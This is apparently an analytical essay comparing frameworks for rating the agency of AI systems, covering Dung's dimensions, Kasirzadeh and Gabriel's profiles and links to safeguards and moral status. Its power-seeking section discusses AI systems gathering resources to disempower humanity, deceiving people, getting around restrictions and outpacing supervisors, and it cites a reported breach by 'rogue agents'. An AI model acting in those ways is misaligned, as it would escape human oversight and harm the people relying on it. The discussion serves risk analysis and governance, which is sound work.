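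Records from real work suggest much shorter horizons than METR's benchmark does. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that extrapolating from METR's results would give figures 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference comes from the people used for comparison, because an expert who already knows a project may finish much faster than the skilled newcomers METR times. Real tasks may also be unclear about what needs doing. Neither factor is specifically about planning ahead.

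A long horizon is therefore good evidence that a system can somehow keep a chain of dependent steps on course, but much weaker evidence of how far ahead it plans. To isolate planning, researchers could give agents all the relevant facts, make mistakes irreversible, and increase the number of steps between a choice and its consequences. The problems used by Corrêa and colleagues come closer to this, because the model receives all the rules and must submit its whole plan before anyone carries it out.

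### Plans on a to-do list

AI agents often write their plans down. For example, a coding agent that has to move a shop's customer records to a new database might first list the steps: copy the records, switch the website to the copy, and delete the old records. The scaffold saves this list and shows it to the model at every turn. One could object that the plan is the scaffold's and not the system's, because the model would not retain it without the scaffold.

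If the system being rated includes the scaffold, a plan stored there can belong to the system. People write plans down too, and a shopping list is still the shopper's plan. Similarly, AlphaGo's tree search runs in ordinary software outside its neural networks, and people don't conclude from this that AlphaGo doesn't plan.

However, being able to read a plan doesn't show that the system uses it. Bush and colleagues' three conditions also help here, and the first is that the system forms the plan. If an engineer wrote the plan and the agent only carries it out, the engineer did the planning. If she only told the model to write one, the model still had to work out what to put in it.

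She could change the list to find out whether it guides the agent. If she adds a harmless step, such as saving a report in a particular folder, and the agent does it, the list is influencing its behaviour. If the agent ignores every change, the list may be only a description written for the user.

To plan, a system must evaluate the list as well as follow it. Suppose the first step, copying the records, is deleted. An agent that then switches the website to an empty database and deletes the only copy of the records is following the list without checking the consequences. An agent that notices the missing step and copies the records anyway departs from the list but plans better. The most convincing evidence of planning would be an agent that follows harmless changes to the list and repairs those that would defeat its goal.

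The scaffold can also affect how well an agent performs. Using the same tasks, METR measured a horizon of 94 minutes for o3 with one set of testing software and 78 minutes with another. The confidence intervals overlapped widely, but o3 did significantly better with the first in a task-by-task comparison. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much recent progress probably comes from tools such as code interpreters and from the software around models. If he is right, a longer horizon may reflect a better way of keeping track of the work, without any change in what the model can foresee.

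The same questions apply to the reasoning that many models write before they answer. When Corrêa and colleagues disguised the names in their planning problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536 tokens. This suggests that writing out the reasoning helped the model work out the plan. Researchers could test this by changing a step in the middle of the reasoning and checking whether the final plan changed to match.

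## Combining the ratings in an agency profile

A coding agent may follow a long plan but do nothing until someone gives it a task, while a cat acts on its own initiative but plans only a short way ahead. Dung doesn't think it always makes sense to ask which of two such systems has more agency. He rates each system on five dimensions and keeps the ratings separate. These ratings form the system's agency profile, which he pictures as a point in a space with five axes.

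| Dimension | Minimum | What raises the rating | Examples that meet the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking or maintaining certain states | Choosing actions by the value of what they lead to | All living things, chess engines |
| Autonomy | Setting itself in motion | Relying more on learning than on innate knowledge | All animals, game-playing reinforcement learning agents |
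| Efficacy | Affecting an environment, perhaps a virtual one or under supervision | Achieving goals in the physical world without help or monitoring | All animals, goal-directed robots |
| Planning | A learned sensitivity to instrumental value | Coherent plans over long periods | Scrub jays, reinforcement learning agents |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | No separate level | Humans, perhaps intelligent animals |

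The first three dimensions help little in comparing animals, because even bacteria have some degree of each. They are more useful for artificial systems, which can lack any of them. Even minimal planning or intentionality requires some intelligence. None of the five dimensions is defined as requiring consciousness, so a being without experiences could in principle get the highest rating on all of them. Dung leaves open whether such a being is possible in nature.

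Someone who says that one system has more agency than another may mean on a single dimension. Dung says that, taken literally, the claim is true if the first system rates at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, in which case it dominates the second. If each system rates higher on some dimension, neither dominates and the two are incomparable.

Two systems are more likely to be incomparable as dimensions are added. Suppose that they never tie and that each is equally likely to be ahead on any dimension, independently of the others. The chance that one system dominates is then one in two with two dimensions, and 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in 16, with five. In practice, a system that does well on one dimension often does well on others, which makes dominance more likely than this calculation suggests.

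### Do the other ratings depend on having goals?

Dung holds that a system without minimal goal-directedness must score zero on the other four dimensions. For three of them, this follows from what the dimension means. Efficacy concerns the effects of goal-directed behaviour, planning serves a goal to be reached later, and a reason for acting must be connected to a goal.

Autonomy is different because a system can work without anyone's intervention and still have no goal. Dung admits that his randomly moving robot is, strictly speaking, autonomous in this sense, but he rates its autonomy zero because real independence arguably requires goals of one's own.

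For autonomy, then, the rule is a choice about which systems to rate. This is sensible, since a river would otherwise get a rating, but it discards information. The random robot gets the same five zeros as a table, although only the robot might roll through an open door and fall down the stairs.

The rule can also make a robot's autonomy rating jump suddenly. Suppose an engineer programs the robot to drive to its charger when its battery runs low. The robot now seeks a certain state from many starting points, so it has a goal, and its autonomy rating rises from zero even though it still moves at random for most of the day. An evaluator could avoid this by recording how independently any system operates, and separately whether it has goals.

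### Are the dimensions independent?

Dung also claims that the other four dimensions are conceptually independent. A system could be high on any of them and low on the rest. Examples can test this claim. The lawnmower on blocks has autonomy without efficacy. A program that starts itself and learns which gambling machine pays best has autonomy without planning, because its choices don't affect what it can do next. A language model that writes excellent plans, but only when asked, can plan without being autonomous.

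Efficacy without autonomy is harder to find, because the highest level of efficacy rules out human assistance. A harvesting robot that waits for someone to press a button and then works alone is a possible example, if help with starting doesn't count as help with acting. A robot that needed a new instruction for every movement would rate low on both dimensions.

Intentionality without planning is the most doubtful combination. If a woman walks to the kitchen because she wants a drink and believes there is water there, she values the walk only because it lets her drink. Acting for this reason requires sensitivity to instrumental value, which is Dung's minimum for planning. A being that acted for reasons without planning could do only things that satisfied it immediately, such as stepping into the sun because it believed the sun was warm. Such a being would be strange but is conceivable, so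 Dung's claim may be correct.

Intentionality also seems to require more than minimal goal-directedness. The woman acts on a belief about what walking to the kitchen will lead to, and the ability to act on such beliefs earns a high rating for goal-directedness. Two of the five ratings therefore partly measure the same ability. This doesn't contradict Dung's independence claim, which doesn't cover goal-directedness.

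Dimensions that are conceptually independent may still be correlated, so that knowing one helps to predict the other, as with a person's height and weight. Dung, for example, expects long-term planning to correlate strongly with general intelligence.

### Rival sets of dimensions

Other researchers use different dimensions, partly because their ratings serve different purposes. Chan and colleagues want to anticipate harms from systems whose designers don't fully control them, so they include underspecification, the degree to which a system can achieve a goal without being told how. They leave out autonomy because they think it combines several things that should be kept separate. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) focuses on how far a system directs itself and scores seven dimensions from 0 to 5.

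| Proposal | Dimensions | Application to systems |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning | An illustration comparing a search engine with a system that compiles literature reviews |
| Dung | Goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, intentionality | Judgements about examples, based on their design or behaviour |
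| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Ratings of four systems, with reasons |
| *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* | Preference rigidity, independent operation, goal persistence | A proposed method of measurement, so far untested |
| Presgraves | Cognitive autonomy, temporal persistence, environmental agency, social agency, creative agency, self-awareness, goal formation | One person's scores for six systems |

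Goals and independence appear in some form on almost every list. Wilson and colleagues likewise observe that definitions of agency rely mainly on autonomy and goal-directedness. The lists differ more in their other dimensions. Only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a separate dimension for the range of tasks a system can do, and only Dung and Presgraves count self-reflection toward agency.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* tries to separate agency from intelligence, which it says most benchmarks for AI agents mix together. For instance, a system can have high preference rigidity, meaning that it consistently keeps the same preferences across tasks, without being intelligent. The paper proposes training probes to measure each property of agency from a model's internal activity. A controller would then adjust that activity until the measurement matched a chosen value between −1 and 1.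 An operator could use this to make an agent in a power station less independent without making it less persistent. The Sokoban experiments showed that changing internal activity can redirect a network's plan, but a general tendency such as persistence may be much harder to locate.

Presgraves scores every dimension twice, once for when the system is working for a user and once for when it is idle. To reach level 4 while idle, a system must still do something that comes from its own internal state after the evaluator removes every prompt, schedule and outside event. The engineer's chatbot, which answered email on a timer, would fail this test. Claude Code averaged 2.29 when working and 0.57 when idle, and everything it did while idle followed a schedule users had set.

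An internal clock doesn't count as a schedule under this test if it only gives the system time to run and the system's own state determines what it does. So a chatbot that ran every minute and acted on its stored notes might pass. But some of those notes would describe earlier prompts, so it may be hard to say whether the activity came from the system or was a delayed response to a user.

### Four profiles compared

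Generality is the fourth dimension in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's 2025 ratings. It runs from a system that can do nothing (G.0) to one that can do every human cognitive task (G.5). A G.1 system has mastered one task, and a G.2 system has mastered a group of closely related tasks. A G.3 system covers several domains that require different cognitive abilities, and a G.4 system covers most human cognitive domains.

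AlphaGo gets a generality rating of G.1 because it only plays Go, and a Waymo car gets G.2 for the group of tasks involved in driving. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get G.3. In the last column of the table, generality level 3 counts as 5, level 4 as 6 and level 5 as 7.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Sum | Sum after renumbering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
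| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 14 |

Dominance ranks three of the six pairs of systems. Claude dominates AlphaGo and ChatGPT, and Waymo dominates AlphaGo. AlphaGo and ChatGPT are incomparable because AlphaGo rates higher on autonomy but lower on every other dimension. Waymo is incomparable with ChatGPT and Claude because it is less general than either but rates higher on autonomy and efficacy.

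If we leave out generality, Waymo dominates both language models, and only AlphaGo and ChatGPT remain incomparable. So whether Waymo has more agency than Claude depends on whether generality is part of agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that generality isn't explicit in all seven of the computer science definitions they compare. Their levels also measure generality against human cognitive tasks, so a cat would rate low even though it acts successfully in kitchens, gardens and trees. Generality seems to describe how widely useful a system is more than how much of an agent it is, but a regulator may have good reasons to record it.

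The levels only give an order, like finishing places in a race, which don't show how far apart the runners were. A.4 is more autonomous than A.3, but the definitions don't establish that the step from A.3 to A.4 is as large as the step from A.2 to A.3, or that it is worth one step of generality. Adding up the ratings would produce a complete ranking, with Waymo first on 14 and Claude second on 13, but only by treating all these steps as equal.

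Renumbering the levels keeps the systems in the same order on every dimension, yet Claude now has a larger sum than Waymo, 15 to 14. Whenever two systems are incomparable, some renumbering will put either one ahead. If A is higher on autonomy and B is higher on generality, we can give A the larger sum by adding a large enough number to A's autonomy level and every level above it, or give B the larger sum by doing the same to B's generality level and every level above it. But if A dominates B, A has the larger sum under any numbering that keeps the levels in order, so dominance gives exactly the comparisons that don't depend on the numbering.

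The efficacy rating already depends on an implicit weighting, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix combines control and environment into a single level. It gives the program that runs a simulated city the same level as the robot that pushes a chair, but a different weighting would rank one above the other. If the program were also slightly more autonomous, and otherwise equal, it would dominate the robot only because of the matrix's weighting. Recording control and environment separately would remove this problem but make more systems incomparable.

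Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* in August 2026. Its abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, lists the same four dimensions. According to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), the revised paper profiles the same four systems, still rates autonomy, goal complexity and generality from 0 to 5, and still places Waymo at A.4. The report describes AlphaGo as more autonomous but less general than ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo as less general than Claude but with more direct physical effects. On these descriptions, both pairs are still incomparable.

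The 2025 version's definition of an AI agent required action "across multiple domains", which AlphaGo doesn't meet, and the paper called the four examples agents or "proto-agents". According to 凤凰网, the new wording is one or more domains, so a system that only plays Go can now qualify.

### A plain chatbot on two accounts

Changing the framework can reverse a comparison. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 above AlphaGo on three of four dimensions, whereas Dung's account seems to favour AlphaGo. Dung gives a chatbot without tools no autonomy and no efficacy. His examples of autonomy include game-playing reinforcement learning agents, and he gives systems that act in virtual environments some efficacy. AlphaGo also chooses moves by looking ahead, which counts towards both goal-directedness and planning. Unless the chatbot rates higher on intentionality, AlphaGo rates at least as high on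 every dimension and higher on some.

The two accounts differ on autonomy because they measure different things under the same name, but on efficacy they rank the same two conditions in opposite orders. Dung ranks acting in a virtual world above influencing the real world through people, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix ranks them the other way round when the degree of impact is the same, so renumbering the levels could not reconcile the two scales. Someone who reads that one system has "more efficacy" than another needs to know which account the rating came from.

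### Would two raters agree?

Dominance depends on the ratings being right, though not on how the levels are numbered. AlphaGo could reasonably get A.4 instead of A.3 if its only task is choosing moves. It would then be rated more autonomous than Claude, so Claude would no longer dominate it. Claude would also no longer dominate ChatGPT if a rater put ChatGPT one level higher on generality. Of the three cases of dominance, only Waymo's over AlphaGo would hold after any one-level change in a single rating.

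To find out how often such disagreements occur, researchers could ask several people to rate the same systems without consulting each other. Simply counting how often they agree would be misleading if most systems are at similar levels. Suppose two raters each put 80% of systems at A.3 and 20% at A.4, and agree about 80% of the systems. By chance alone, they would agree about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

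κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these raters agree much less well than 80% suggests.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned their own ratings and say that the dimensions still need consistent measures. Presgraves was the only rater in his study, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how well independent raters would agree. He had developed Airi, the AI companion that ranked first, and had used it for about eleven months. He scored the other five systems from documentation and known product behavior.

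Airi averaged 3.71 when working and 3.86 when idle. The idle score relies on the exception for internal clocks, and Presgraves says that a rater who rejected the exception would give the affected dimensions no more than 2. If all six of Airi's idle scores of 4 fell to 2, its average would drop to 2.14, and it would lose most of its lead over the next highest system, Hermes, an agent that does scheduled work overnight and has an average of 1.86.

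The scores also tend to move together. If each system's 14 scores varied independently, one would expect few cases of dominance, but one system dominates the other in ten of the 15 pairs. Airi dominates all five others, and Hermes dominates the remaining four. Self-direction in one area may bring self-direction in others, or the rater's overall impression of each system may have influenced every score. Scores from one person can't show which explanation is right.

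Presgraves's method does make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. For each score, he recorded the test the system passed, the evidence, and why the system did not qualify for the next level. A second rater can then see whether they disagree with him about the facts or about what a level means.

### Model, system or deployment

Raters also need to agree on what they are rating. "Claude" could refer to a model, to that model with a particular scaffold and tools, or to a particular company's use of the whole system. The four profiles are inconsistent on this point. The Claude profile specifies a model with tools, but not who uses it or for what, whereas the Waymo profile describes a car already operating on public roads.

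Kasirzadeh and Gabriel emphasise that profiles change. They suggest that better reasoning can increase autonomy and goal complexity, that memory lets a system carry out longer sequences of actions, and that adding an agent to a service with hundreds of millions of users can greatly increase the agent's efficacy. They ask when such changes turn an agent into a different one, and recommend regularly reassessing agents for each deployment.

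A model can be part of many systems, so it doesn't have a single profile of its own. For example, one company might use a model to handle complicated research requests under close supervision, giving that system a profile of A.2, E.2 and GC.4. Another might let the same model restart a crashed server whenever necessary, giving that system A.4, E.3 and GC.1. Taking the highest level on each dimension gives A.4, E.3 and GC.4, but neither system has that profile. It may be a useful warning, since a third company could try to combine the two uses, but it would be a mistake to report it as a measurement of the model.

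A model and the product built on it can differ greatly. Presgraves gave ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5 Pro, an average rating of 1.57 when working, the lowest of his six systems. He attributes the low rating to the product, which mostly waits for requests, and says the underlying model is highly capable. The probes in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* would measure activity inside the model, so they might detect a strong tendency to persist even if the product stops after every reply.

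For most purposes, it is best to rate the deployed system, because that is what acts. But the company that trained the model may not have enough information to do this. Anthropic, for instance, sees only individual actions in its customers' software. The customer knows what the agent is for and what it can access, but usually can't inspect the model. A reliable profile may therefore need evidence from both the company and the customer.

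### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They argue that any measurement of agency must be relative to a reference frame, because the properties that Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) and a later work by Moreno treat as essential to agency each depend on a frame. The choice of what to rate may be part of this more general problem.

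Barandiaran and colleagues' condition of individuality requires a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The placement of that boundary determines whether a language-model agent that consults its saved notes is remembering what it did yesterday or reading about it in its environment. The condition that an agent regulates its exchanges with its surroundings depends on the same boundary. The condition that an agent has norms requires deciding what its goals are, and a system's goals can be described in more than one way, as in the earlier example of AlphaGo's goal complexity.

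Agency ratings can be objective even though they are relative to a frame, as measurements of speed are. If a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres per hour relative to a train travelling at 100, she moves at 105 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and anyone who measures her speed relative to the train should get 5. Similarly, two people who agree on a system's boundary, tasks and environment can check whether it completes those tasks without help.

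Dung agrees with Dennett that the patterns an observer notices from the intentional stance are objective. Abel and colleagues' claim is compatible with this view if choosing a frame only determines which pattern the observer measures.

The comparison with speed is imperfect because we have a rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, but none for converting a rating of a model into a rating of a product that uses it. We can also use any frame we like in physics, whereas some frames for agency seem plainly worse than others. If we choose a strange enough goal, we can describe a rock as "steering" itself towards the bottom of a hill, but as with Dennett's lectern, ascribing the goal doesn't help us predict anything new.

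Some changes of frame also change what is being rated. If we draw the boundary around a chatbot and its user together, the combined system starts on its own, makes plans and acts on the physical world. This is a rating of a person using a chatbot, so it doesn't contradict the claim that the chatbot waits for a prompt. Comparisons are most secure when they hold in every frame that someone could reasonably choose. A cat has more agency than a thermostat whether or not we count the cat's collar as part of it, but whether a chatbot remembers yesterday's conversation depends on whether we count its notes as part of it.

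## What agency ratings explain and what they are used for

Dung defends his five dimensions of agency on the grounds that they are useful for tasks such as comparing AI systems with animals or thinking about AI ethics. He allows two readings of this defence and doesn't choose between them. On the metaphysical reading, an account's usefulness is evidence that it captures what agency really is, because capturing this would explain why the account is useful. On the pragmatic reading, usefulness is the only aim, and there may be no independent facts about the nature of agency to capture. On both readings, the defence fails if the ratings turn out to be useless, even if the dimensions are reasonable.

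### Six virtues

Dung lists six virtues that an account of agency should have, and argues that his has them all.

| Virtue | What it requires | Why Dung thinks his account has it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin-neutrality | Agents need not be products of evolution. | Each dimension could come from evolution, design or some other source. |
| Multiple realisability | Different materials and structures can support agency. | No dimension requires a biological brain. |
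| Distinctive epistemic role | Agency explains something that intelligence, sentience or rationality does not. | Bacteria have minimal agency but seem neither intelligent nor sentient. |
| Faithfulness | The account fits established usage, or has good reasons to depart from it. | Earlier research connects each dimension with agency. |
| Determinacy | For most things, there is a fact about whether and how far they are agents. | Researchers can study every dimension empirically. |
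| Informativeness | The account conveys a lot about how agents differ. | A profile contains more than a yes or a no. |

The evidence that agency has a distinctive role is rather weak. It shows that agency applies to different things from intelligence or sentience, but not that the difference matters. The same is true of weighing more than a cat, which has no theoretical importance. For the difference to matter, agency ratings have to explain or predict something that other scores don't.

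The individual dimensions in Dung's account are easier to defend as faithful to existing theories of agency than the account as a whole. Each dimension comes from an existing theory, but these theories disagree about which things are agents. For example, a philosopher who thinks that agents must act for reasons would deny that a bacterium is one. Dung includes acting for reasons as a dimension, but he counts anything with minimal goal-directedness as an agent, so his account still conflicts with her view of which things are agents.

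Dung points to clear verdicts, such as that an unassisted language model lacks autonomy, to show that the account is determinate. But people can agree on clear cases and still disagree on borderline ones, and they most want ratings for the difficult cases, such as an agent that runs on a timer. There is also a trade-off between determinacy and informativeness, because each extra dimension tells us more about a system but gives raters one more thing to disagree about.

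### Agency and capability

A capability score measures how well a system does a task, but not how many errors build up before someone checks its work. Suppose a company has two AI agents that each process 50 invoices a day. Agent A gets 2% of them wrong, and a clerk checks its work every evening, so on average one wrong invoice builds up between checks. Agent B gets only 0.5% wrong, so the company checks its work only every 20 working days. By then it has processed 1,000 invoices and got about five wrong. If it also pays the invoices, the company has already lost money on those errors by the time anyone checks.

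Agent B is more capable, but its mistakes last longer and may cost more. Ratings of autonomy and efficacy would indicate this risk, unlike an accuracy score. However, a manager who already knew the time between checks and the agent's access to a bank account would learn nothing more from the ratings. They are mainly useful as a summary for someone, such as an insurer, who has to compare many systems and can't study each one in detail.

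Autonomy and efficacy ratings probably add more to a capability score than ratings on other dimensions do, because they depend partly on what people allow a system to do. If planning correlates as strongly with general intelligence as Dung expects, a planning score may add little. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's goal complexity and generality are already close to being measures of capability. This is awkward for a theory of agency, since the most informative ratings are then the ones that depend least on the system itself.

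Goal persistence, one of the dimensions in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, might be an exception. When a website refuses access, one agent may give up while an equally capable one looks for another way in. That difference would come from the agents themselves rather than their permissions.

Researchers could study a few hundred deployments to test whether agency ratings improve predictions of incidents such as deleted files and unauthorised payments. They would compare predictions based on capability scores alone with predictions that also use the agency ratings. Deployments of the same model would be especially informative, because the model's own capability would be the same in each.

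### Is agency a real category?

Dung assumes that artificial systems could be agents. This assumption is fairly modest, since he leaves room for research to overturn it, though it may seem to beg the question against someone who doubts that machines can act. Its usefulness for comparing machines is not evidence that it is true. An art historian could usefully rate statues by how lifelike they are without having any reason to think that a statue could be alive.

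This gap matters mainly on the metaphysical reading. The ratings could be useful simply because machines differ in independence and foresight, whether or not these qualities constitute agency.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) leave open whether AI systems have agency and write about their autonomy instead. Their reason is that philosophers usually explain action by mental states that AI systems are not known to have.

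Another objection, which also applies to people and animals, is that agency is not a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects how the world is divided, whatever anyone's interests are. Gold is a standard example of a natural kind. Weeds are not one, because a weed is just a plant that somebody doesn't want. According to this objection, agency is more like "weed" than "gold", because "agent" is a convenient summary of many facts about how a system senses, remembers, chooses and acts. The summary works well when applied to people because people are so alike.

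Treating agency as a natural kind could lead to bad predictions. The agents we know best are people, who are bundles of habits, impulses and partly conflicting aims. But someone who thinks agency is a natural kind may suppose that it has a pure form, usually the perfectly consistent pursuit of a goal, and that AI systems will approach this form as they improve.

Chai and Railton list seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this more or less independently. They call these a connected "functional kind" because together they let a system pursue a goal over time as circumstances change. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A grain of sand might drift along the same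 path without any such organisation.

This gives a good reason to group the capacities, but the grouping is less useful for machines than for animals. The capacities tend to occur together in animals, so if a newly discovered mammal pursues goals, we can expect it to move by itself and learn. Engineers can build the capacities separately. A chatbot may write excellent plans and never start anything, so we can infer much less about what else it can do from calling it an agent.

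The pragmatic reply is that a category can be useful without being a natural kind. Gardeners find the word "weed" useful without expecting botanists to discover what all weeds have in common. Dung's account suits this reply because it keeps the ratings separate. But it assumes that each dimension is unified, and autonomy doesn't seem to be, since a system can start itself without having learned anything.

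### Power-seeking

Some researchers fear that an AI system could become more intelligent than people while pursuing goals that ignore human welfare. It might then gather resources and influence, because these help with almost any goal, and leave humanity powerless. Dung doesn't defend this prediction, but he assumes that the danger would come from systems with both intelligence and agency, and asks which parts of agency matter. He admits that this assumption is controversial.

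| Dimension | Why a low rating should limit the danger | What the rating has to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | A system without goals won't systematically try to gain power. | How the system behaves |
| Autonomy | A system that needs prompting or can't learn can't oppose people for long once they notice. | What it does unaided, whatever its permissions |
| Efficacy | People who carry out its suggestions can stop doing so. | What it can affect, including by routes nobody meant to leave open |
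| Planning | Disempowering humanity would probably take many coordinated steps. | What it is able to do |

He is less sure about intentionality. A system that can reflect on its goals and revise them may be harder to predict and control, but some philosophers argue that it would be less prone to dangerous power-seeking.

Dung gives three exceptions to the argument about autonomy and efficacy. People could deliberately suppress or kill others using a system that has neither. A system could also cause massive harm by deceiving the people it talks to. Finally, a system with low ratings might find ways to become more autonomous and efficacious.

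The arguments from low autonomy and low efficacy depend on what a system actually does, which may differ from what its owners have allowed. A rule that an agent must ask before going online gives no protection if the agent can get around it. AI Frontiers describes how people eventually traced the "rogue agents" behind the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, back to OpenAI. A rating based only on those agents' permissions would have been too low. Judging whether a system might gain autonomy also requires knowing how much it could do unaided if its restrictions failed.

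Both arguments also rely on people noticing that something is wrong. Rob Price, who co-founded a company that sells software for AI agents, warns in Mondaq's *Keeping AI Agents From Going Rogue* that supervisors often stop checking properly. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, add that machines make decisions far faster than people can oversee them. If an agent acts once a second and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to assess each action, she can assess only 120 of its 3,600 actions in an hour.

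Needing prompts is also less of a limit than it sounds, because a popular chatbot receives them all day and most users couldn't tell if its answers also served some other aim. Dung says that a system that depends on prompts can't keep amassing resources independently, but limited planning is a more important obstacle, since a chatbot without saved notes can't easily carry a plan from one conversation to the next.

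### Moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog, for example, wrongs the dog itself, not just its owner. On the dominant view, the dog has moral status because it is sentient, meaning it can have pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Most philosophers accept that sentience is enough for moral status, but they agree less about whether it is necessary. Some have suggested that a kind of agency would be enough even without consciousness. Dung doesn't endorse this, but he uses his dimensions to ask what kind of agency it would have to be.

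A system that doesn't seek or avoid anything has no interests that could mean we owe it something, so minimal goal-directedness is necessary. But goal-directedness isn't sufficient, because a system such as a thermostat can pursue a goal without the goal mattering to it.

Planning could give a being an interest in its future. On one account, death is bad because it frustrates long-term goals. A novelist who dies halfway through a book loses the chance to finish it, while a creature that lives entirely in the present has no long-term project to lose. If that is right, planning may be especially relevant to whether it is wrong to kill a being, or perhaps to shut down a machine permanently.

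Dung thinks that planning is still not enough for moral status, because how far in the future an interest lies doesn't determine whether it matters morally. For example, if the owner of the program that schedules the felling of oaks eighty years ahead deletes the schedule, it is hard to believe that anyone has wronged the program. A rat that looks only a minute ahead can suffer, and most people think its suffering matters. Planning therefore seems to affect what we owe to a being that already has moral status, but not whether it has that status.

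Dung considers intentionality more promising. A being that reflects on its interests and endorses them cares about them, and this care might be what makes them matter. But a program could compare its goals with a list and label each one "endorsed", which doesn't seem like care. A defender could require more, for example that endorsing a goal changes how the system resolves conflicts between its goals. People who think that only sentience counts would probably answer that care requires feeling.

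A hypothetical being feels neither pleasure nor pain, but it has spent decades writing a history of its planet and, on reflection, wants to finish it. If destroying this being would wrong it, sentience isn't necessary for moral status. Defenders of sentience can reply that it is difficult to picture such a being without also picturing its disappointment. This reply has some force, because everyone we know who has pursued such a project had feelings.

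Efficacy seems irrelevant to moral status. A woman with locked-in syndrome matters just as much when her eye-tracking computer breaks, and a trading program surely doesn't gain moral status when an engineer connects it to a real account. If any part of agency gives a system moral status, it has to be something about the system itself.

### Matching safeguards to profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed their profiles for governance. They describe two existing approaches to regulating AI: setting safeguards in proportion to risk, as the European Union's AI Act does, and setting rules for particular sectors, such as road safety rules for self-driving cars. They think both would work better if regulators knew more about each agent's properties, and they connect each dimension with a different kind of safeguard.

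| Dimension | At low levels | At high levels |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Periodic review | Continuous monitoring, with a way to override the system |
| Efficacy | Basic controls for systems confined to a simulation | Comprehensive safety measures and impact assessments for systems that act physically |
| Goal complexity | Comparing outputs with instructions or human work | Techniques for checking work that people can't easily evaluate, or for examining the system's internal reasoning |
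| Generality | Measures for one domain | Measures that cover several connected domains |

Keeping the dimensions separate is useful because a high rating on one calls for a different response from a high rating on another. For a program that summarises documents, it may be enough to compare its summaries with ones that people wrote. A robot that does one simple job in a warehouse needs safeguards to keep it from crushing someone, even though its goal is just as easy to check.

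The method can become circular when a rating depends on supervision. Suppose a hospital's software automates one task, while a pharmacist directly oversees everything else. The software is rated A.1 for autonomy, so a regulator decides that periodic review is enough. The hospital then removes the pharmacist to save money. The rating that justified light regulation no longer holds, but nobody may find out until the next review. A regulator could avoid this by making the pharmacist's oversight a condition of the lighter rules.

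Profiles can also leave out important risks. According to HackerNoon's *Agentic AI Governance Frameworks 2026* (2026), Singapore's voluntary January 2026 framework stresses agents' access to sensitive data as well as their ability to change their environment. Two AI research assistants could have the same levels on all four of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions, but one that reads medical records needs stricter protection against leaks than one that reads public reports.

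*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes regulating agency itself through measures including mandatory testing, limits on agency in particular domains and an overall ceiling to prevent risks to society. If the measurements worked, this would be simpler to enforce than safeguards tailored to each system's agency profile. But a ceiling makes sense only if the measured properties are themselves dangerous, whereas tailored safeguards allow a highly autonomous system to operate under stricter supervision.

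### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They describe five levels of agent by how much of a program's operation an AI model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it decides how to use a tool, and at the fourth, it controls which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

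To compare the levels, they collected statements about agents from research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news articles. They considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. For some, such as efficiency, they expect more autonomy to bring both benefits and risks. For privacy, safety and security, they expect the risks to grow. They think security changes most at the highest level, where agents can write their own code and developers can't foresee everything they might write. At the first four levels, developers control the code agents can use.

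Mitchell and colleagues support human control with the example of a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. They conclude that full autonomy has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit, while systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and harms.

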